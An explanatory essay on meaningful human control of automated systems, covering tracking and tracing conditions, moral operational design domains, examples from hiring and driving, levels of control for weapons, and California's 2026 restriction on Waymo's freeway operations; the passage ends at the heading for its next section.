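# Meaningful human control of sociotechnical systems: the four-property account and the limits of relying on operators

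## Responsibility gaps, tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should stay in control of automated systems in a way that lets them answer morally for what those systems do. It arose in debates about weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and researchers now also apply it to cars, medical software and hiring tools. The idea applies to the whole sociotechnical system, which is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and physical surroundings that shape how it works. For example, how a car with automated steering behaves depends partly on its driver, its maker's sales material, traffic law and the layout of the road. A narrower term, human-AI system, refers to the people and AI components that work together during operation, taken as one unit.

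The idea of meaningful human control is a response to the responsibility gap, which arises when an automated system causes harm for which no person can properly be held responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagined an advanced version of AIBO, a robot dog sold by Sony that could learn words and new ways of walking. The imagined dog experiments with its gait, finds that galloping saves battery power, and one day runs into a small child and injures him. The parents own the dog and switched it on, but they could not know that it would start to gallop. The maker knew that the dog would learn, but had no control over what it learned in the family's flat.

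Matthias used the operating manual to explain why ordinary machines do not raise this problem. By setting out in the manual what a device will do in normal use, the maker passes control of it to the operator, the person who uses or supervises it. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. This transfer of control fails when a machine changes its own rules while it runs, because no manual can list what it will do. Nor is every mistake a manufacturing flaw. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error in the place where it works, so errors are part of the method. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

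Some philosophers deny that the gap follows. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, compares the user of an autonomous system with a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at that moment, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive. In the same way, the owner of a self-driving car cannot predict a particular crash but can foresee the kinds of crash that may happen. The chapter also distinguishes a true responsibility gap, in which no one is to blame, from the "problem of many hands", in which several people share the blame and the difficulty is dividing it. For example, when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a sleeping crew member, whoever failed to check the doors and the ship's designers had all contributed.

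The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable, which can happen even with ordinary software. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses Herbert, a personnel executive who rejects an applicant on the advice of recommendation software. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, its reasoning is hidden, and Herbert has good grounds for trusting it. On one analysis that Kozlovski reports, Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination because he could not have known that he was discriminating. The epileptic driver, by contrast, knew the risk. The practical question is therefore how to ensure that somebody always has the kind of knowledge the driver had.

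### From weapons to other automated systems

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread through *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36. The British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 doctrine note from its Ministry of Defence called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and said this could be legal. Article 36 replied that a promise of "human control" means little, since some person always sets the parameters of a mission. It asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. First, the people planning and launching an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason for selecting an object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. Second,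 a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reduced the demand for meaningful human control to two premises for delegates at United Nations talks. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control. Such a person's control is only nominal, because they are formally in charge but lack the knowledge, time, means or authority to change the outcome.

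Liu and Xu (2025) recount in *Human-controllable AI* that the concept was a central theme of the United Nations discussions on autonomous weapons by 2014. It soon spread beyond the military field. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that transport accidents, healthcare practices and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. According to Kozlovski, researchers have since applied their framework to surgical robots, diagnostic algorithms, smart homes and autonomous vehicles. It was later applied to hiring, one of the two worked examples at the end of this section.

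### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account of control on compatibilism, the view in the philosophy of free will that people can be responsible for their actions even if ordinary causes fully explain those actions. Modern compatibilists look at the process that led to an action and the person's relation to it, and part of that process can run through a machine. If responsibility instead depended on a special human power to escape causation, handing a decision to a machine might by itself end responsibility.

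The theory they used comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who published it in 1998. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action only if she has guidance control over it. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book, Fischer and Ravizza start with the first approximation that the action must issue from the agent's own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism. By "mechanism" they mean the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation or a phobia.

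They then replaced "weakly" with "moderately", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* explains why. A person with an insane pattern of sensitivity to reasons would still count as weakly responsive. Requiring strong responsiveness would excuse anyone who knowingly does wrong, because they have ignored a good reason. In the encyclopedia's example, Matilda is enjoying a dance and would not stop for $100 but would stop for $1,000. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 and not for $1,001, her behaviour would follow no rational pattern. If she would also stop for any larger sum, and for other incentives of similar weight, she is moderately responsive, even if she would keep dancing after hearing that her mother was hurt. She may well recognise that she ought to help her mother, in which case she is receptive to the reason but does not react to it, and she is to blame.

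The mechanism behind a person's actions must also be "the agent's own". She owns it when she has taken responsibility for it. This means that she sees that her choices have effects, accepts that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and has formed both beliefs on proper evidence, not through trickery or brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. Because she chose the method knowing it was random, she cannot blame the coin for the outcome.

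Critics object that this makes responsibility depend on how people see themselves. A person who never regards himself as the source of a harm would escape responsibility, although others often blame him for exactly that failure. Fischer and Ravizza defend their account, and the dispute continues. A similar problem arises in organisations that run automated systems, where an engineer or a manager may sincerely regard the machine's behaviour as somebody else's responsibility.

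### The two conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act. Reasons-responsiveness then becomes the tracking condition and ownership becomes the tracing condition. Both are necessary for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the human-AI system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. In the original wording, it must do so "demonstrably and verifiably", however many layers of software or machinery stand between a person and the final effect. A thermometer tracks temperature in this sense because its mercury column rises and falls with the temperature of the room and stays where it is when only the humidity changes. A system under meaningful human control should vary with the relevant people's reasons in the same way.

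A single correct reading does not establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. Let P be the statement that children are present at a target, and M the method, human and technical, for finding out. M tracks P if two conditionals hold:

- if P were false, M would not report P;
- if P were true, M would report P.

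The tracking test covers possible situations as well as the actual one. A system must respond to both the morally relevant facts and the reasons of the people who deploy it, so that its behaviour would change if the facts gave them reason to change their plans. Probabilistic systems can pass if someone sets a reasonable threshold for how reliable they must be.

Good results can hide a failure of tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well because it had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Their second example is a cockpit gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows this, but not for a new crew that nobody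 has told. Since the gauge is the same in both cases, we cannot tell whether a system tracks by examining the device alone.

The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one designer or user with a proper moral and technical understanding of it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and also that others may legitimately blame or praise them for those effects.

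Tracing gets its name from cases in which responsibility goes back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be incapable of control when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving. With complex technology, responsibility often traces back to other people. A pilot ought to check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will allow him to do his duty, but he depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work he cannot repeat. If the systems then prevent him from avoiding a collision, through no fault of his, responsibility may trace back to those people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers have a duty to make such checks possible for the people who will rely on their work.

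A system can meet either the tracking or the tracing condition without meeting the other. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. If the weapon has done what the commanders had good reason to want in every operation so far, and would have acted differently had their reasons differed, it meets the tracking condition within that range of operations. It still fails the tracing condition, because nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. The wolf classifier would be the reverse case if the engineer who trained it had discovered that it relies on snow and accepted that people would blame her for its mistakes. It would then meet the tracing condition but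 fail the tracking condition, because it would keep sorting by snow regardless of what she wanted.

### From two conditions to four properties

A designer who accepts both conditions still has to decide whose reasons the system should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that no general rule can settle this. The reasons may be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers, and a system can be under meaningful human control even when it overrides its operator. They suggest that a self-driving car should obey the traffic rules and respect some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not a driver's own interpretation of them. How responsive a system should be also depends on its setting. A robot in healthcare should react to a user's distress more readily than one in a shop. Kozlovski adds that the reasons, once weighed, may not favour any single course of action.

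Tracing does not specify who must understand a system or how well. It might be enough to know how the system usually behaves, or it might take expert knowledge of its inner logic. Even the less demanding standard can require a lot in military use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular setting, the means of switching it off, the risk that an enemy takes over its software, and the training of the people who monitor it. Commanders may be unable to assess all this even if a procedure requires them to.

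In 2022 a group at Delft University of Technology set out to turn the two conditions into something that engineers could work towards. Its members came from engineering, computer science, philosophy of technology, ethnography and design. They used abductive reasoning, which starts from a desired result and looks for what could bring it about. The result they wanted was meaningful human control, and the working principle was tracking and tracing. The members proposed solutions that might realise both, grouped the proposals by theme and condensed the themes into four properties:

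- Property 1: the human-AI system has an explicit moral operational design domain, a statement of where and how it ought, and ought not, to operate, and the AI component keeps within it. This serves tracking, and it helps tracing because the statement makes people aware of what is morally at stake.
- Property 2: the people and the AI components have compatible representations, that is, pictures of the task, the situation and each other that agree well enough for them to work together. This serves tracking.
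- Property 3: the relevant people have the ability and the control authority (the permission and the means to exercise control) that their responsibility calls for. This serves tracking, because they can bring a straying system back within its limits, and also tracing, which is meant to supply people able to prevent harm as well as people to blame.
- Property 4: explicit links connect the actions of the AI component to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. This serves tracing.

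The Delft group holds that a system completely lacking any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, and that a system with all four might still fall short. Each property comes in degrees, and improving any of them should improve tracking or tracing. Deciding how much is enough in a given setting requires studying that setting closely.

The group reached these claims by abduction, which yields plausible means to an end but does not prove that no other means exist or that the list is complete. The claim of necessity therefore rests on the group's considered judgement. With Property 4, the group deliberately goes further than the original theory. The 2018 definition requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" their responsibility, whereas Property 4 requires people to be aware of it when they decide, and requires a record that others can inspect. An engineer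 could not then excuse herself by saying she had never thought of the machine's behaviour as her responsibility.

Even complete meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway to gain an advantage. In their view, this case meets both the tracking and tracing conditions, because the weapon does what she wants for her own bad reasons and the attack can easily be traced to her. Such control ensures that someone can be blamed for the attack. However, the weapon would fail the tracking condition if the relevant reasons were those of the law rather than the commander's.

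### Whether the concept is too vague to use

That last example partly supports the common complaint that "meaningful human control" is too vague to guide anyone. Liu and Xu report that the concept has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, noted that the phrase was spreading without the words "over individual attacks" that Article 36 had attached to it. Without those words, different speakers could mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack.

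Part of this vagueness was deliberate. Roff and Moyes say that the word "meaningful" mainly marks a concept that still needs a shared definition, and that its openness gave states room to negotiate. Kozlovski makes a similar point about the philosophical version, which leaves "understanding" unspecified so that it can fit different technologies. This openness is of little help to an engineer writing a specification.

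The tracking and tracing conditions answer a good part of the complaint. They give definite verdicts on the wolf classifier and on the weapon whose programmers and commanders each rely on the other, and the reasons for those verdicts can be checked. The questions they leave open are mostly moral. Two people may agree on the definition of tracking and still disagree about whether a car tracks the right reasons, because they disagree about which rules of the road matter. A sharper definition would not settle that. But the complaint still applies as long as a company may choose for itself whose reasons count and how much responsiveness is enough, because it can then claim meaningful human control on terms that suit it. The four properties, especially Property 1, are meant to make those choices explicit.

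### Two running examples

The Delft group explains its properties through two imagined systems, which the following sections also use.

The first is a conditionally automated car. It keeps its lane, adjusts its speed, detects objects and events on the road, and deals with pedestrians and other vehicles. In normal circumstances it can complete a whole trip without help, which the manufacturer stresses in its advertising. The driver may take her hands off the wheel, but she must supervise the car at all times and take over when it signals her with a visual message and a loud alarm. The car does not monitor whether she is paying attention. Its software for recognising objects and predicting behaviour uses machine learning, trained on data that the developers gathered in long tests on public roads.

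The second is a hiring system built on video interviews. Applicants record answers to questions the employer has written. An AI component relates their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity, willingness to learn and conscientiousness, and scores their suitability for the job. The developers trained it on interviews with the company's current employees, paired with their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who go through to the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer receives an explanation of them. The employer values the system because it replaces a slow first round that needed extra screening staff. The employer also hopes to make its workforce more diverse, and believes that software is less likely to discriminate than people are.

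Human control is difficult for different reasons in the two cases. The driver may have only moments to act, and a mistake can injure people who never chose to be involved with the car. The employer has days or weeks but may never learn of a mistake, because the applicants the software rejects disappear from the list. The training data could lead to such mistakes. Performance reviews record what past managers rewarded, and the current staff may share features unrelated to competence, much as the wolves in the photographs shared a background of snow.

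## Property 1: deciding whose reasons count and setting moral limits on operation

Many people have reasons that an automated car could track. Its driver wants to get home quickly, its manufacturer wants to avoid lawsuits, legislators want orderly traffic, and a cyclist in the next lane wants to arrive safely. When these conflict, designers have to decide which reasons the car should follow.

### The proximity scale

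In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed ordering such reasons on a proximity scale, from proximal reasons, which are close to the action, to distal reasons, which are further away. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes that they do not define the scale exactly, but that proximal reasons are often simpler and closer in time to the action. In their example, a car is about to steer right, and the most proximal explanation is the driver's intention to steer right. Increasingly distal explanations are her intention to leave the highway, her plan to go home, her wish to get to bed early and her general goal of doing well in her profession.

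The scale also covers people who are far from the car. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, explains that distal reasons describe why a system adopts a strategy, while proximal reasons describe how it applies that strategy. Society has distal values and norms, and a driver has proximal reasons. A legislator can therefore have some control over a car if its speed changes whenever she changes the speed limit.

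Near and distant reasons usually agree. They conflict, for example, when the conditionally automated car is behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line and the driver, who is late for work, asks it to overtake.

| Whose reason | The reason | What the car would do |
|---|---|---|
| The driver, at this moment | She intends to overtake | Cross the line now |
| The driver, this morning | She plans to be at work by nine | Cross the line if waiting would make her late |
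| Legislators | They prohibit crossing a solid line | Wait |
| The cyclist and the wider public | They value the cyclist's safety | Wait and keep its distance |

We can find out which reason the car tracks by changing one thing at a time. If it tracks traffic law, it will not cross the solid line however late the driver is, but it may overtake once the line ends and the other lane is clear. If it tracks the driver's plan, it will cross the solid line when she is late and wait when she has time.

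The proximity scale does not settle which of these the car should do. Here the distal reasons seem weightier, since saving a few minutes does not justify endangering a cyclist. But the more distal reason should not always take priority. If a child runs into the road and the car can avoid her only by crossing the line, a car that put the legislators' prohibition above the driver's immediate intention to swerve would hit her.

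Designers therefore need an order of priority as well as a scale. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) provides a partial order of priority in its *Order to Adopt*, the rules under which it licenses autonomous vehicles. Manufacturers must certify that their systems comply with traffic law except when breaking it is necessary to make the occupants or other road users safer, so the car may cross the line to protect the child but not to shorten the driver's trip.

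### Whether a system should follow what people want

Veluwenkamp objects that the intentions, plans, goals, norms and values on the proximity scale are not reasons, and that people can have them without good reason. He distinguishes motivating reasons from normative reasons. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts and, on the account he uses, consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If the sky stays clear, she had a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason.

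The same mistake can be dangerous in a car. Suppose a driver intends to steer right because she believes her exit is open, but a road crew has just closed it. A car that tracks her intention will drive into the roadworks, while one that tracks her normative reasons will stay on the highway, because the closure is a reason not to turn.

Veluwenkamp also argues from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, on which the tracking condition rests. A person with an irresistible addiction responds to motivating reasons, since she takes the drug because she wants its effect and believes the drug will produce it. She lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. The reasons-responsiveness that the theory requires must therefore concern normative reasons, and so must the tracking condition if its plausibility comes from that theory. Veluwenkamp would keep the proximity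 scale but apply it to normative reasons, from proximal to distal.

Veluwenkamp's account is clearer about the commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what she wants, but on this account it fails the tracking condition because the presence of civilians counts against the attack whether or not she cares about them.

Veluwenkamp reports that one of the philosophers he criticises suggested in reply that the scale may already contain the distinction, with motivating reasons at the proximal end and normative reasons at the distal end. He answers that both kinds occur at every distance. A driver can be wrong about whether a right turn leads to the exit, or about whether going home early will help her career. His answer seems correct, and it also applies to distant people such as legislators, who make mistakes too.

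A better reply is that engineers have no direct access to normative reasons. They can only work with what people intend, say, value and enact, and treat these as evidence of what there is good reason to do. Traffic law then deserves more weight than a driver's impulse because many people have argued over it and tested it against experience. Accepting this reply means conceding that a system should respond to normative reasons, but the proximity scale remains useful as a list of places to look for them. It follows that if a value the designers recorded turns out to rest on a mistake, they must change the system, even if the people who held that value are still attached to it.

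Veluwenkamp's account has a problem of its own. If normative reasons are facts, a car that always did the right thing would meet the tracking condition even if nobody could influence it, and it would be odd to call this human control. The tracing condition would then have to make the control human. Veluwenkamp reaches much the same conclusion with a different argument.

His argument starts from the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. If I should visit my mother because she is my mother, the reason is agent-relative, since it refers to me. If I should visit her because the visit would produce happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, and anyone in a position to produce that happiness has it too. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Suppose a car injures a cyclist. Some supporters of the tracking condition work out who is responsible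 by asking whose reasons the car was following. If the reason to protect the cyclist belongs equally to the driver, the designer and the legislator, this question has no useful answer.

Veluwenkamp offers three solutions. Supporters could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would put them at odds with many versions of consequentialism. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but they would then lose the support of the theory of responsibility. Or they could stop using the tracking condition to assign responsibility and use only the tracing condition for that. He prefers this last option, and it suits designers best because they can then ask what a system should respond to without first settling who will be responsible for it.

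### From "can" to "ought"

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. The term comes from the car industry, where a human driver is responsible outside the domain. The approved domains that California DMV (2026) publishes describe what the car can do, mostly in terms of places, hours, weather and speeds. For example, Mercedes-Benz may deploy its system on certain freeways and highways in daytime at 40 miles per hour, but not in heavy fog, heavy smoke or snowstorms.

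In *Meaningful human control*, the preprint that presented the Delft group's four properties, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) argue that designers must also state what a system ought to do. They give the example of a hammer, which can physically be used either to drive in nails or to injure someone. Users can tell by common sense which use is acceptable, and they are responsible for respecting that limit. The limits on using a complex human-AI system are much less clear, so designers need to write them down.

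The result is the moral operational design domain, which contains three kinds of elements. Material elements include roads, obstacles and weather. Relational elements are the interactions between people and machines, such as those between a car and a pedestrian at a crossing. Moral elements are the reasons at stake. For the car, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list safety, shorter travel times and greater independence for older people.

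A system should operate only where it can and ought to. The hiring software can score an applicant's face, but letting it do so may be wrong. Conversely, there may be good reason for a car to take an elderly passenger to hospital through a snowstorm, but that does not mean the car can do it safely.

### Drawing up the domain

Designers begin by modelling the setting. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend doing this with an ontology, a structured list of the kinds of things in the setting and the relations between them. For the car, the ontology would include lanes, cyclists, schools and road crews, and record that children gather outside a school at certain hours. This step affects all the later ones, because designers cannot set a limit that refers to something missing from their model.

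The designers then find out which moral reasons matter in that setting. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest reviewing earlier literature and cases, interviewing people, holding workshops, and sorting what people say by the values they express, which language-processing software can help with. If stated values are evidence of normative reasons, the designers' choice of whom to ask matters a great deal. A carmaker that interviews only its customers will hear a lot about travel time but little about what it is like to repair a road beside moving traffic.

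Different groups' reasons will conflict. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask for an inclusive specification and careful communication, but they offer no rule for choosing between those reasons. Designers can remove some conflicts by changing the system, for example by having a car take a slightly longer route to avoid a school at closing time. For the others, somebody has to choose, and the written domain should record which reason was overridden, who decided and why, so that people who lost the argument can challenge the decision later.

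The designers next turn these choices into limits that people and software can apply. For example, they could replace "Respect vulnerable road users", which is too vague, with "Do not overtake a cyclist where the line is solid, except to avoid a collision", which is precise enough for a programmer to implement and for a cyclist to dispute.

A moral operational design domain can be explicit and still set the wrong limits. An employer could, for example, state openly that speed matters more to it than fairness. Veluwenkamp's criticism is useful here because, if the domain has to reflect the reasons people really have and not merely its author's wishes, applicants can argue that the employer's document is mistaken as well as unwelcome.

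### Enforcing the limits

Geofencing is the simplest way to keep a system inside its domain. Designers draw a boundary on a digital map, and the software checks the vehicle's position or planned route against it and keeps the vehicle from crossing it. The boundary can also change during operation. Under California's rules, when an emergency official sends a geofencing message, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

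Envelope protection limits what a system does, wherever it is. The idea comes from aviation, where the flight envelope is the range of conditions, such as speed and angle, in which an aircraft can fly safely. The protection system blocks any pilot command that would take the aircraft outside this range. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose applying the same method to interactions between people and machines, including machines without a physical body. In the overtaking case, the car would block a request that left the cyclist too little room. Hiring software could block a command to score applicants for a job that its designers had excluded.

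Some limits concern results across many cases, and no single action breaks them. For these, designers can try to give a probabilistic guarantee, which is a statement that the chance of an unacceptable result is below a set level. Suppose that an employer wants to be 95 per cent confident that the pass rates of two groups of applicants differ by less than 5 percentage points. It tests the software on 400 applicants from each group, and 30 per cent of one group and 26 per cent of the other pass. The observed gap is only 4 points, but chance could have made it look smaller than it is. The standard error of the gap is

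√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 400) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 points. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is therefore about 4 + 1.645 × 3.2, or 9 points, and the employer cannot give its guarantee. With the same pass rates, it would need to test about 11,000 applicants from each group.

Even a successful guarantee holds only while future applicants resemble those in the test. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that such approaches may fail in real applications. The guarantee also concerns a numerical proxy for what people care about. For example, two groups can pass at equal rates even though the software misjudges many individuals in both.

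Moral limits are harder to enforce than physical ones, mainly because no instrument can measure fairness or respect the way a car measures its speed. People also disagree about morality much more than they do about speed. Designers can often replace a moral limit with a physical one, for example by closing the streets around a school to automated driving at certain hours. The substitute will be wrong in some cases, since it also excludes the car on a school holiday and does nothing to protect a child two streets away.

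Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues conclude that the boundaries of a moral operational design domain will remain blurred. They want people, not the AI component, to decide when the system should depart from those boundaries, and people may also decide not to use AI in a given setting at all. Property 1 requires the AI component to keep within an explicit domain, but if the boundary is blurred and people may authorise exceptions, it can be hard to tell whether the system has done so. One practical answer is to list the doubtful cases in advance and name the person who decides each of them.

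### A moral domain for the hiring system

In the hiring example, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest that the employer's moral reasons could include reducing discrimination and considering more applicants. Applicants could care about autonomy over self-representation, meaning a say in how they present themselves. The table shows one possible domain based on these reasons.

| Status | Use or situation | Reason | Who decides, or how the limit works |
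|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Scoring answers for a job that many employees in the training data hold | The performance reviews give some evidence about that job | The software checks the job title against an approved list |
| Permitted | Inviting every applicant above the pass mark to the next round | The employer can consider more people | The head of recruitment sets the pass mark before the round opens |
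| Forbidden | Scoring facial expressions | Applicants cannot reasonably control this part of how they present themselves, and the employer has not shown that it bears on the work | The developers remove this input |
| Forbidden | Scoring applicants for a job outside the training data | The scores would have no basis | The software refuses the command |
| Forbidden | Using the recordings to assess people after the employer hires them | Applicants agreed to an interview, not to monitoring | The software deletes the recordings when the round ends |
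| Doubtful | An applicant's accent or speech impairment may have lowered the score | The score may reflect the voice and not the answer | A named recruiter watches the interview and decides |
| Doubtful | An applicant asks to answer in writing | The applicant's autonomy conflicts with comparing everyone in the same way | The head of recruitment decides and records why |
| Doubtful | The pass rates of two groups move apart | The software may be discriminating, or the groups may differ in relevant experience | A panel that includes staff and applicants' representatives decides, and scoring stops until it does |

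The ban on scoring facial expressions removes a function that the example system was built to perform. An employer might object that faces reveal useful traits. The table makes that dispute specific, because the employer would have to show that expressions predict performance in the job and explain why this outweighs the applicants' interest in how they present themselves.

The limits also differ in how easily software can enforce them. It can easily check a job title but cannot reliably detect when an accent has lowered a score. The recruiter will learn of such cases only if applicants can report them, and the applicants in the example never see their scores. The domain would therefore require a change to the system, such as a notice with instructions for requesting that a person review the interview.

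Even if everyone follows the table, the employer's goal of a more diverse workforce still conflicts with using software that learned from the current one. The domain can limit the damage by requiring the software to stop when pass rates diverge, but it cannot show how to recognize good applicants who differ from the current staff.

### If-then rules for weapons

The hiring table connects each situation to a person or a check. In 2021, Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed a stricter version of this idea for weapons in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They reject any single formula for all weapons. The Dutch government had suggested that human control at the planning stage could be enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this would leave a weapon unrestrained after launch, which is dangerous if civilians then enter the area. Israel's Harpy NG, for example,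 can fly over an area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars. But banning all autonomy would also rule out systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which states have long accepted as a defense against incoming missiles.

They propose "bridge rules" that connect general principles to particular uses of a weapon. The "if" part of each rule describes what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. Relevant facts include whether the target is a person or an object, whether civilians are present and whether the weapon uses learned behaviour. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

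- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
- L4: a program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
- L5: a program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after planning or activation.

For example, L4 may be enough for a weapon that only defends against objects such as missiles and operates in a sufficiently structured setting. An attack on a target that people chose during planning may proceed at L3, where the operator confirms that nothing relevant has changed. L3 may also be acceptable for attacks on people in a desert or on the high seas, where there are no civilians. L4 would not be enough there, because a person must be able to check whether any targets are wounded or surrendering.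 Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour make a weapon less predictable, so they call for L1 or L2.

L5 is incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on space and time are so tight that a person really chooses the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the British Brimstone missile, which in one mode searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has marked out. They would not make an exception for this mode, because the missile selects the target, not the operator. An earlier version that worked only in this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force asked for modifications that let a person select the target by laser.

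The bridge rules and a moral operational design domain both tie limits to a description of the setting, but they differ on cases nobody has foreseen. Amoroso and Tamburrini make L1 and L2 the default and allow lower levels of control only where states have agreed on an exception. A new weapon therefore starts under close human control, and a government that wants to relax that control has to persuade others. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set no such default, so a company that draws up its own domain may be tempted to treat whatever the document omits as permitted.

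This default would work well in hiring, where a recruiter could review any application that the table does not cover. It is harder to apply in a car, because a driver may not always be able to take over immediately in an unfamiliar situation. The bridge rules also require someone to judge whether a setting is "sufficiently structured" and to notice when it stops being so.

### California's limit on Waymo

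In a recent dispute over driverless cars, a regulator narrowed their operational design domain after they failed to respect a limit inside it. Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred it from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Its cars could still carry passengers on other streets.

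Waymo's cars began driving into closed construction zones on freeways in the spring, and in May the company stopped its freeway rides. It then recalled 3,871 vehicles and kept them off highways until it could update their software, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The rides resumed in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

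The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", which is the legal test for an immediate restriction under rules the state approved in April 2026. The rules let the DMV restrict an operational design domain by area, road type or weather. The manufacturer can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

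Waymo already had an explicit domain, because California requires manufacturers to declare one and to certify that their cars are designed to be incapable of driving autonomously outside it. But a road crew can close a freeway lane inside that domain, and each car then has to recognise the closure for itself. The DMV replaced this limit, which the cars had to perceive, with one that a map can show. The new limit is much easier to enforce, but it also keeps the cars off every stretch of freeway where nobody is working.

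The reasons on each side came from different people. Passengers had reason to want shorter trips. The DMV's spokesperson told KQED that the agency based its finding on the danger to construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The workers had not chosen to use the service and gained nothing from a faster ride.

Waymo answered that the incident on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. It has also cited its overall record, which by its own figures includes 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers have. That record is a strong reason to let the cars operate in general, but it does not show that they are safe around road crews, because an average over all miles can hide a danger to a small group. A probabilistic guarantee about total injuries would have the same weakness. However, the restriction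 moves trips to surface streets, where cars encounter more pedestrians, and a full moral assessment would have to count that risk too.

California's rules make it easier to narrow a domain than to widen it. In an August 2026 statement, Waymo (2026) reserved the right to restrict its own operations at any time. After the DMV's order, it also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which Aguilar Prieto (2026) lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A manufacturer that wants to add a new type of road must apply to the DMV and wait for approval. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default for weapons likewise places the burden of proof on those who want to loosen restrictions.

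Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their domain before the freeway rides can resume in California. The company will supply this evidence itself. Its return in July also followed software updates meant to solve the problem. As of 18 November, the DMV had given no date for a decision, and Waymo was still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

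## Property 2: making human and machine understanding compatible

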